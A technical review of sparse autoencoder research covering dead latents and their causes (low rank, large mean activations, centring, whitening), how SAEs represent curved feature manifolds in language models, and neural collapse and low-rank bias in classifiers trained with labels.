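SAEs trained on attention outputs always had more dead latents than SAEs trained on the residual stream. Rank explains much less of the variation within each group than between the two. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 differ in effective rank by less than 1%, yet with k = 32 one SAE had 45.7% dead latents and the other 0.3%. With k = 128, the SAE for the attention output at layer 23 had more dead latents than the one at layer 15, even though the layer 23 output has a higher rank.

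### Active subspace initialisation

Wang and colleagues suspected a mismatch between randomly chosen starting directions and the directions in which the activations vary. Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, changes only the starting weights:

1. Collect a batch of activations, subtract the average and compute the singular value decomposition.
2. Put the top singular vectors into the columns of a matrix V. Wang and colleagues normally used 768 of the 4,096.
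3. Draw a random decoder D and project its directions onto the span of these vectors, replacing D with VVᵀD.
4. Set the encoder to the transpose of the new decoder.

Training then proceeds as usual, and the weights can leave the subspace. For the attention output at layer 15, with 32,768 latents and k = 50, the number of dead latents fell from about 16,100 to 4, compared with 55 for AuxK. The reconstruction error, as a fraction of the baseline error, fell from 0.334 to 0.317, compared with 0.322 for AuxK.

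At layer 7, active subspace initialisation had a lower reconstruction error than AuxK, even though it left 5,308 dead latents and AuxK left 98. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,000 to 1 million, active subspace initialisation again left more dead latents than AuxK at the largest sizes but reconstructed the activations better. Many of the latents that AuxK revives therefore seem to contribute little to reconstruction.

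Wang and colleagues replaced the optimiser Adam with SparseAdam to remove the remaining dead latents. Adam scales each step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. While a latent is inactive, both averages decay towards zero. With the researchers' settings, the next gradient moves a weight by about three times the learning rate, and leftover momentum keeps moving it on later steps. This jump can make the latent inactive again. SparseAdam updates the averages and weights only when the gradient is non-zero. With 1 million latents, the combination reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to under 1%.

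Two further experiments fit the low-rank explanation. Projecting onto a random subspace made the SAEs worse, and the method barely helped on the residual stream at layer 15, which is nearly full rank. The method also failed when training started with a large k and gradually reduced it, apparently because the latents drifted out of the subspace early on. He et al. trained the Llama Scope SAEs with this kind of schedule.

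Wang and colleagues call low rank "a key factor" in their abstract, but write in their discussion that the causal mechanism is unresolved and could involve optimisation or competition between latents. Their experiments show that the starting directions matter, but don't isolate the effect of rank, because attention outputs and residual streams can differ in other ways, including the size of their average.

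### The effect of a large average

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with the same settings on many networks. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. In the networks with many dead latents, a few outputs were large and barely changed between inputs.

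Suppose one output is always close to 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If an encoder direction of length 1 has a weight of 0.01 on the large output, that output adds about 10 to the latent's pre-activation on every input. The other outputs typically change this sum by only about 1, so the pre-activation is always positive. If the weight is −0.01 instead, the pre-activation is always negative, and the latent is dead before training starts.

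Simon and colleagues measure this effect with

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the average activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each output. The square of ‖σ‖ is the total variance. They derive the share of latents that are never positive as follows:

1. Split the pre-activation w·x into a shift, w·μ, which is the same for every input, and a signal, w·(x − μ), which varies.
2. For random directions w of length 1 in d dimensions, the shifts approximately follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. The signal of a typical latent has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d.
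3. If the signal is also normally distributed, its largest value over N inputs is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26.
4. A latent is never positive if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives −C/γ.

The probability is therefore

P(never positive) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels out. In a TopK SAE with n latents, a latent also has to reach the k largest. When γ is large, the shifts largely determine the ranking, so the pre-activation has to reach roughly the k-th largest shift. This lies t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above zero, which gives

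P(never among the k largest) ≈ Φ(t − C/γ)

The table gives the results of both formulas for an SAE with 8,192 latents and k = 64, for which t is 2.42. The last column includes the latents that are never positive.

| γ | C/γ | Never positive | Never among the 64 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.001% | about 3% |
| 8 | 0.53 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 0.28 | 39% | 98.4% |
| Limit for very large γ | 0 | 50% | 99.2% |

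The approximation for TopK is accurate only when γ is above about 3, so the 3% is a rough figure.

### Testing the formula

Simon and colleagues first tested the formula on synthetic data. Each point was a sum of 5 out of 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, plus a constant added to one output. As they increased the constant, the share of dead latents rose steadily and closely matched the predicted share of latents that are never positive. Adding a constant leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, so low rank cannot explain this rise.

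They then measured γ and counted dead latents, before any training, for 454 combinations of network and layer. The networks process text, images, proteins or DNA. The rank correlation between γ and the number of dead latents was 0.82 for latents that were never positive and 0.89 for latents excluded by TopK.

Some of the predicted values also match the measured ones, which a rank correlation alone cannot show. For AlphaFold3, γ is about 15, and the autoencoder started with about 98% of its latents dead, as the formula predicts. The formula overestimates how many latents are dead when signals have heavy tails. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations rather than the 4.3 the formula assumes, so some inputs activated latents that were predicted to be dead.

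The correlations also depend on rescaling each token's activation before measuring γ. Without this step, the correlation within the image model DINOv3-7B was −0.61. Rescaling is reasonable because, when the biases are zero, multiplying a token's activation by a positive number does not change the order of its pre-activations.

### Slow recovery and centring

In principle, training can solve the problem by moving the offset b towards the average activation. In the synthetic experiments, the offset moved about 99% of the way within 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or less. When γ was 30 or more, it moved only 50% to 70% of the way in 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of latents stayed dead.

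One reason is that the gradient of an encoder weight includes the input as a factor, while the gradient of the offset does not. If the average activation is large, the active latents learn to reconstruct it before the offset does, which leaves little error to train the offset. When Simon and colleagues froze the offset, latents that started with only negative pre-activations never recovered, but those that had only ranked too low to be active did, because the active latents shrank. AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so it gives no gradient to those with negative pre-activations.

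The length of the average activation affects how many latents stay dead, even when γ is the same. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead, but the average activation is about 160 times longer in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3.

Centring avoids the wait by setting the offset to the average activation before training. In AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. In the middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring. The additional live latents were useful, since a centred SAE with 2,048 latents matched 100 of 187 biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 matched 73.

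The average subtracted to centre the activations has to be typical of the data. In one layer of the text model ModernBERT-Large, 34.5% of latents were dead without centring. Subtracting the arithmetic mean raised this to 88.3%, because a few very long token vectors had distorted the mean. Subtracting the geometric median instead, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, left no latents dead.

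The average activation may also affect the results for attention outputs. Wang and colleagues started all biases at zero and computed the singular vectors from centred activations, but gave the SAE uncentred ones. Projecting the encoder onto the chosen subspace therefore removes any part of the average outside it. If the direction of the average were unrelated to the singular vectors, 768 of 4,096 directions would keep about 19% of its squared length. If those directions also held 80% of the variance, γ would fall by about half.

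A random subspace would shrink the average and the variance by about the same factor and leave γ unchanged, so that control does not rule out this explanation. Repeating the experiment on centred attention outputs would separate the two causes.

### Evo1 and extreme low rank

Low-rank activations can cause dead latents even when their average is not large. Suppose centred activations vary along a single direction v, so each activation is sv for some number s. The pre-activation of latent i is then s(wᵢ·v). The k latents with the largest values of wᵢ·v are active when s is positive, and the k with the most negative values are active when s is negative. At most 2k latents can ever be active, so with k = 64 and 8,192 latents, at least 98.4% are dead.

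In the middle layer of Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of the 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Simon and colleagues found that 96% of latents were dead at the start of training without centring and 73% with it, and about 58% were still dead after training. All the latents that stayed dead had positive pre-activations on some inputs, but these never ranked among the 64 largest.

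The next table shows the share of latents that were dead before training in six of the 19 networks compared. For each network, it uses the layer with the most dead latents after centring. Effective rank was computed from covariance eigenvalues after rescaling each token.

| Network | Effective rank, share of width | Original activations | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1 | 0.07% | 96% | 73% | 0% |
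| DINOv3-7B | 0.12% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| ESM3 | 1.4% | 99% | 21% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.1% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| ModernBERT | 38% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 46% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Before centring, DINOv3-7B and ModernBERT had similar shares of dead latents despite their very different effective ranks. After centring, only networks with an effective rank below about 2% of their width still had many dead latents. Even among these networks, effective rank was only loosely related to the share of dead latents. DINOv2-L, another image model, had an effective rank of 1.3% of its width, but only 2.3% of its latents were dead.

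Simon and colleagues also whitened the Evo1 activations gradually. They replaced each eigenvalue λ with λ^(1−a) and raised a from 0 (no change) to 1 (equal variance in all components). The share of dead latents fell steadily from 73% to zero when a reached about 0.6. Because only the spectrum changed, this is good evidence that concentrated variance causes dead latents in Evo1. Dividing each output by its standard deviation left 49% dead, since this does not remove correlations between outputs.

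Active subspace initialisation did not help much on Evo1. It reduced the number of dead latents only when the subspace had one or two dimensions, which forces all the latents to start on a line or in a plane. Larger subspaces did not reduce the number because a few directions still dominate within them.

It is less clear whether the same mechanism matters for attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B. If encoder directions are random, the variance of pre-activations differs across latents with a standard deviation of about √(2/PR) times the mean variance, where PR is the participation ratio. This is 71% of the mean for a ratio of 4 but under 5% for a ratio of 1,000. Moderate low rank should therefore give few latents a large advantage at the start. The effective ranks of about 2,500 do not show whether this applies here, because they are computed from singular values and the participation ratio could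 be far lower.

### What whitening does to the reconstruction loss

Let eᵢ be the reconstruction error along the i-th principal component and λᵢ the variance of that component. The ordinary loss is the average of Σeᵢ². If we train on whitened activations and measure the error there, it becomes the average of

Σ eᵢ²/λᵢ

In the whitened loss, an error of 1 in the original activations adds 0.001 along a component with a variance of 1,000 and 1 along a component with a variance of 1. Leaving out any component entirely adds the same amount, however little it varied originally. In Evo1, ignoring all but the top four components adds 1% of the total variance to the ordinary loss, but 99.9% of the total whitened variance (4,092/4,096) to the whitened loss. An SAE trained this way has to reconstruct weak directions, including any that contain only noise, as faithfully as strong ones.

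Whitening might be desirable if the network relies on low-variance directions, as the SciQ test by Li and colleagues suggests. But it makes every eigenvalue equal, so an SAE trained on whitened activations cannot show that the original activations were low-rank.

An SAE can encode whitened activations without changing the loss if it converts its output back before computing the error. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) describes this procedure. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. With TopK, whitening raised the accuracy of predicting a concept from a single latent from 75.4% to 80.9%, while the share of variance explained fell from 83.7% to 79.4%. Simon and colleagues attribute these gains to the reweighted loss, but the procedure Sarawatula and Klindt describe does not reweight the loss.

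### Dead latents as a sign of low rank

The share of dead latents depends heavily on how the SAE was trained. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on the attention output at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 15% with 16,384 latents and k = 128 to 87% with 65,536 latents and k = 32, although the activations had the same effective rank throughout.

Latents that start out active can also die during training. In a centred ReLU SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, Simon and colleagues found that geometry left no latents dead at the start, but a strong sparsity penalty left about 80% dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports more dead latents on synthetic data when only about 15 latents could be active at a time, especially in Matryoshka SAEs. Some of these dead latents did activate, but too rarely for the test to count them as alive.

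Active subspace initialisation removes nearly all dead latents from some attention SAEs without changing the activations, so a lack of dead latents is not evidence that the activations have full rank.

The number of dead latents is therefore a poor measure of rank. It is more informative if we centre the activations well and count before training, which removes the effects of the mean and the optimiser. Even then, a high count mainly indicates extreme concentration like that in Evo1, which the covariance eigenvalues of the same activations would show directly.

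## Whether sparse autoencoders capture curved low-dimensional structure

Language models seem to represent some features as low-dimensional curved shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week, rather than as single directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent such a shape with a few latents that span its subspace, or with many latents that each cover a patch of the shape. SAEs trained on real activations mostly use more latents than the subspace has dimensions. Their reconstructions still preserve much of the shape, but a researcher who inspects one latent at a time is unlikely to see it.

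### Features that are manifolds

The additive mixture of manifolds from the first section describes an activation as

x = Σ mᵢ, summed over the few features that are active

where each mᵢ is a point on a manifold with its own small subspace. A sentence about a cold Wednesday might combine a point on a circle of weekdays with a point on a curve of temperatures.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a multidimensional feature is more than a sum of simpler ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. For example, a location feature might split into independent latitude and longitude, and a dog-breed feature with one direction per breed would split into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible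 because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other.

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features in GPT-2 by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and scoring 1,000 groups. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, and each formed a circle with the days, months or years in order. They found few other groups they could interpret, and did not know whether few exist or their method missed others.

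Bhalla and colleagues examined layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Besides the weekday cycle and the bowl of colours, they found that temperatures and ages formed lines, years formed a helix, and geographical coordinates formed a branching tree.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. They averaged the activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages followed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. Changing the activations within those six dimensions alone, to match the average for a different count, was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

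### Whether the points in between mean anything

A curve drawn through a few average activations fills the gaps between them by interpolation. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation from one temperature's average to the next, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "chilly" and "warm" changed smoothly, as in the first section's example of Wednesday and Thursday. This suggests that the interpolated points are meaningful too. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such a curve match the distances between the resulting output distributions.

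In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) question this interpretation for weekdays. When they moved activations around the circle at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. Late layers translate activations almost directly into token scores, so smooth changes there are weak evidence that the model represents anything between Wednesday and Thursday.

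The researchers also looked for text whose activations fall between the days of the week. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the circle instead of along it. Activations from web text formed seven clusters after they removed the effect of context.

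If weekdays are seven separate states, an SAE with one latent per day describes them accurately. The same argument would not justify splitting a continuous quantity such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues did not test, into separate latents.

A model may also represent a circle without using it to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The sum appears around layer 18, but the circle for the answer appears only at layers 22 to 25. Yet Engels and colleagues changed the answers of two other models by moving the representation of the starting day around its circle. Both results can hold if the circle identifies the starting day or month and the calculation uses ordinary numbers.

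### Capture and tiling

Suppose a manifold spans k dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues define an SAE as capturing it if a fixed group S of at most k latents reconstructs every point x on the manifold to within a small error ε:

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, with i running over the latents in S

Here zᵢ(x) is the value of latent i and Dᵢ is its decoder direction. The latents then work like coordinates for the whole manifold. The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different patches, and which has two forms, shattering and dilution.

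| | Latents used for the manifold | Latents active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | at most k | the same group everywhere |
| Shattering | many | about one |
| Dilution | many | several, changing gradually along the manifold |

This definition of capture is too strict for most SAEs because their latents cannot be negative. Two latents at right angles reach only a quarter of the plane. For a circle centred on the SAE's offset, any two latents reconstruct less than 75% of the variance. Four latents in two opposite pairs reconstruct the circle perfectly, with at most two active at a time. A limit of 2k latents would therefore be fairer.

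### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under four conditions:

1. The manifold lies in a k-dimensional flat subspace, after subtracting an offset.
2. Some group of k decoder directions spans exactly this subspace.
3. The coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions, is less than 1/(2k − 1).
4. The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

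An idealised encoder that uses orthogonal matching pursuit then captures the manifold with an error ε of order λ. At each step, it selects the decoder direction that best matches the remaining error and refits the coefficients. Low coherence prevents it from selecting directions outside the group.

The third condition is hard to meet. The limit on μ is 0.33 for a circle, 0.20 for a sphere and 0.09 for the six-dimensional character count. Tiling always violates it, since any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Opposite pairs, which are common among dense latents, also violate it. A trained encoder also computes its latents in one step and usually cannot make them negative. The theorem therefore shows what an ideal encoder could do with suitable directions, but not that training will find them.

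### A benchmark with known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, and placed each in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus very slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs on two million data points. The SAEs had 512 latents, with between 3 and 25 active at a time.

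The capture score for a manifold is the share of variance in its true contribution that the SAE still reconstructs when all but a few latents are set to zero. The latents kept are the ones whose decoder directions best explain that contribution.

The score was highest with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents. With many more, redundant latents became active at each point and individual latents became less specific (dilution).

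Even the best setting does not fully capture the manifolds. The subspaces have about 2.6 dimensions on average, so reconstructing four manifolds exactly would typically take about ten active latents. The benchmark is also easier than a real network in one respect, because its 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total and can all fit at right angles to one another in the 128-dimensional space.

### Results on real activations

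The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and all but one of these explained less than 89%.

When Bhalla and colleagues repeated the capture test on the real manifolds, explained variance levelled off only after the number of latents was well above the dimension of the subspace. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. However, pairs of latents with opposite directions could account for up to twice as many latents as dimensions, so only latents beyond that number are evidence of dilution.

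Individual latents responded to parts of a manifold. For calendar years, some latents were active for years with the same last digit, while others followed the decade. For weekdays, different latents were most active near different days.

The latents divide up a quantity more neatly in some cases than in others. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained on several layers at once, and found ten latents for the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, with two or three active at a time. Together, the ten closely reproduced the curve of 150 averages, with slight kinks.

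*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found a similarly orderly arrangement for how deeply brackets are nested in Gemma 2 2B. More than two-thirds of the top latents were selective, including one for text outside any brackets. For the size of numbers, however, the paper reports that latents responded erratically and that none rose or fell steadily with the number.

Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions matched poorly between SAEs, but the codes for points on the same manifold matched well. This supports the view that SAEs preserve the geometry even though single latents don't show it. The finding only applies to the part of the activations that the SAEs reconstruct. Most of these SAEs miss 11% to 15% of the variance, which could include parts of the curves.

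A correct label for a single latent can still mislead. For example, "active at 35 to 55 characters" accurately describes one latent, but not the character count that it represents together with nine others. Increasing that latent moves the activation in a straight line, so the activation soon leaves the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may be why changing a single latent often fails to steer a model reliably.

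### When tiling wastes latents

Tiling is a problem if it takes latents away from other features. Suppose a manifold is active on one token in ten, and one more latent would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.001, for an average gain of 0.0001 per token. A latent for a new feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens might lower the loss by 1 each time, but its average gain is 0.00001. Training would then tend to use the extra latent to cover the common manifold more finely.

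Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this into a model with two exponents. The i-th most common feature is active with a probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and giving it n latents reduces its loss in proportion to n^(−β). The total loss is lowest when the number of latents for feature i is proportional to

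i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

The number of features represented grows in proportion to the number of latents N if α is less than β, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is less than α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a hundred times as many latents would represent only 25 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents represented 3 million features.

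The evidence on α is weak. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the frequency of latents fell with their rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which would mean no waste. Tiling also changes how often latents are active, so neither interpretation of the slopes is reliable. A more speculative estimate of α, from language model scaling laws, is 0.07 to 0.34.

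β depends on the manifold. It was about 0.05 for the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions. When the distance from the centre also varied, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably one pair pointing in opposite directions along each axis. Engels and colleagues saw distance from the centre vary in their weekday, month and year groups, which is evidence against severe waste of latents.

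The encoder may explain why distance matters. A ReLU latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. On a circle of radius 1, a threshold of 0.9 selects an arc of 52 degrees. At radius 2 the same threshold selects 127 degrees, which is no longer a narrow patch, and at radius 0.5 it selects nothing. TopK instead keeps the k latents with the largest values, and rescaling an activation does not change which latents those are if the biases are zero. TopK SAEs might therefore keep tiling, but the experiments used only ReLU and JumpReLU.

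Even then, simple curves should waste few latents. In the earlier example with one active latent, doubling the number of latents around a circle cut the error about fourfold, which corresponds to β = 2. The same reasoning gives β = 2/D for a surface with D coordinates, so with α = 0.34, only surfaces with six or more coordinates would take up most of the latents.

If SAEs used many latents to tile each curved feature, many decoder directions would be almost parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they investigated, those neighbours were dead. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE trained on the image classifier InceptionV1, though some may be duplicates. They leave open whether real SAEs waste latents on tiling.

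### Regrouping latents by when they are active

If a manifold is spread over many latents, researchers can try to put the group back together. Similar decoder directions are an unreliable guide, since latents that capture a plane may be perpendicular and latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, then fit an Ising model, which comes from statistical physics:

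p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together, given the state of all the other latents, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For example, text about the weather may activate both a temperature latent and a rain latent. The two are correlated, but their coupling can be zero once the model accounts for a general weather latent.

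Captured manifolds produce mostly positive couplings, shattered ones mostly negative couplings, and diluted ones a mixture of both. The method groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, then keeps the groups whose codes have only a few strong principal components. On the synthetic benchmark, the groups were clearest when about 8 to 16 latents were active.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared five measures of similarity using three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The clearest separation between the three concepts came from the Ising couplings and the probability that one latent is active when another is. Cosine similarity between decoder directions did not separate them clearly. The test was small, and the researchers had used labels to choose the nine latents.

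When applied to a full SAE without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one that seems to follow measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call recovery after training "possible but unreliable", because many latents respond to several things at once. Diluted manifolds, the kind the researchers found in real SAEs, are the hardest to regroup.

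### Testing the groups

A search through thousands of latents can find groups that look low-dimensional by chance. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. Each corner might represent one possibility, such as first-person text, and points in between might represent mixtures. Thirteen candidate groups passed the geometric checks, but so did three groups of randomly chosen latents used for comparison.

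The main test was whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single latent in the group did. Five of the 13 candidates passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three random groups did. If the five passes were assigned at random among the 16 groups, all three random groups would still fail 29% of the time, so the comparison needs more controls.

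Levinson also pushed activations towards particular corners and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, while the candidates that qualified for this test scored between 0.12 and 0.42. Only one candidate had both a better prediction score and a positive steering score, and the judge could not reliably identify text from one of that candidate's three corners.

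Given the weekday results, researchers also need to check where activations from natural text fall. Even if a group has the right shape and affects the output, the points between its clusters may not represent anything.

### Using blocks instead of single latents

An autoencoder can also be designed to learn small subspaces from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the code into blocks of several entries. The encoder selects whole blocks by their norm, and the entries within an active block can take any values, including negative ones, so one block can represent an entire circle.

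On synthetic sums of manifolds, the best-matching block reconstructed 93% to 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. A block in an ordinary SAE is a single latent, so the low score mainly reflects how the SAE splits each manifold across latents and doesn't show that the full reconstruction lost the manifolds. The synthetic data also followed the same assumptions as the block design.

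The results on real networks depend less on those assumptions. In InceptionV1, SAE latents for curved lines each responded to a narrow range of orientations, while a single block covered all orientations. In the image model DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when Fel and colleagues allowed them 16. A block can still output any point in its subspace, so researchers have to examine where the activations fall within it to find the curve.

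## How training with labels compresses representations

Training a classifier with labels can shrink its final activations to fewer dimensions than there are classes, however wide the layer is. Every image in a class has the same label, so preserving the differences between two photographs of dogs does not reduce the training loss. The general causes of low rank, such as weight decay, then tend to remove those differences.

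### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets. They continued training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. During this last phase the networks approached four properties, which the researchers named neural collapse:

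1. The final hidden activations for all training images of a class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
2. After centring, the class means have equal lengths, and every pair forms the same angle, which is as wide as possible.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The classifier chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

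Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. In general, C class means form a regular simplex, and the cosine between any two centred means is −1/(C − 1).

The second property determines the rank. The centred means sum to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. Their inner products form a matrix proportional to I − J/C, where J is a C × C matrix of ones. I − J/C sends the vector of ones to zero and leaves every vector at right angles to it unchanged. It has C − 1 equal non-zero eigenvalues and one zero eigenvalue, so the centred means have C − 1 equal non-zero singular values. In a fully collapsed network with 10 equally common classes and 512 final dimensions, the effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank are all 9.

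Real networks only approach this state, so different measures of rank can give very different results. If the variance within classes is 1% of the variance between them and is spread evenly over the 512 dimensions, the participation ratio is 9.2 and the effective rank from eigenvalues is 9.9, but the effective rank from singular values is 99.

### From the rank of the labels to the rank of the features

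Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an informal derivation of the low rank for a network with two linear layers. Let X contain one training input per row, and let Y be the label matrix, with one column per class and a 1 in the column of the correct class. A network that fits the labels exactly satisfies

XW₁W₂ = Y

where XW₁ contains the hidden activations. The argument has three steps:

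1. Y has rank C, and a product cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. W₂ has only C columns, so its rank is exactly C.
2. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps W₁ᵀW₁ − W₂W₂ᵀ constant. If the weights start near zero, this difference stays near zero, so W₁ has approximately the same rank as W₂.
3. The hidden activations XW₁ therefore have a rank of about C, and centring removes one more dimension.

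Without the second step, the hidden activations could vary in many extra directions that W₂ maps to zero, and the network would fit the labels equally well. The labels limit how many directions the network needs, but the training process has to remove the others.

The derivation also assumes that the outputs equal the label matrix. Correct classification requires only that the right class gets the highest score, and two dimensions are enough for that. If the class means are placed at different points around a circle, and each class is scored by the inner product between its direction and the activation, each mean scores highest for its own class. Solutions with a rank below C − 1 are therefore possible, and theorists have disagreed about when training should favour them.

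### Is collapse the best solution?

Much of the theory uses the unconstrained features model. It treats the output of the earlier layers as numbers that training can set freely, and includes only the last L weight matrices explicitly. When L is 1, collapse is the best solution under weight decay.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, proved that collapse is no longer optimal with more layers, specifically with three weight matrices and at least 10 classes, or with four or more matrices and at least 6 classes. Their model has ReLUs between the matrices, squared error as the loss, and weight decay on the matrices and the free features.

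The proof constructs a better solution. For 10 classes, it uses five directions in the intermediate layers, and each class activates a different one of the ten possible pairs. The last ReLU raises the rank back to 10, so the final matrix can still produce separate labels. In general, the intermediate rank grows only as the square root of the number of classes. All images of a class still share one point in the last hidden layer, so the first property of neural collapse still holds but the second does not.

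*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With linear layers, collapse stops being optimal at two matrices and 6 classes, or three matrices and 4 classes. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* shows a similar bias toward lower rank even without weight decay.

This happens because a product of low-rank matrices can be larger than a product of higher-rank matrices with the same norms. Suppose the table of free features and the L weight matrices each have squared entries that add up to 1. If each matrix has r equal nonzero singular values, those values are 1/√r. When the matrices' singular vectors align, the nonzero singular values of their product are r^(−(L+1)/2), which shrinks faster with depth when r is large.

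The next table applies this formula to three arrangements of 10 classes. It gives the margin, which is the smallest amount by which the correct class's score exceeds any other. In the second arrangement, the classes form five pairs, and the two classes in a pair lie in opposite directions along their own axis.

| Weight matrices | Simplex, rank 9 | Opposite pairs, rank 5 | Circle, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
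| 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0048 |

The simplex has the largest margin with one matrix, the pairs with two or three, and the circle with five. Neighbouring classes are only 36 degrees apart on the circle, compared with 96 degrees in the simplex, but with five matrices the circle's scores are large enough to give it the larger margin. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* proves that the circle is the best arrangement in the limit of infinite depth, among solutions with certain symmetries.

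Training can still end in collapse when a better solution exists. Garrod and Keating proved that when weight decay is weak, some collapsed solutions are stationary points where the loss does not curve downward in any direction, so gradient descent can settle there. They also found that as layers get wider, the set of weights that produces collapse gains dimensions faster than the set for any lower-rank solution. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* adds that random starting weights in very wide layers push the scores towards a simplex at the first step.

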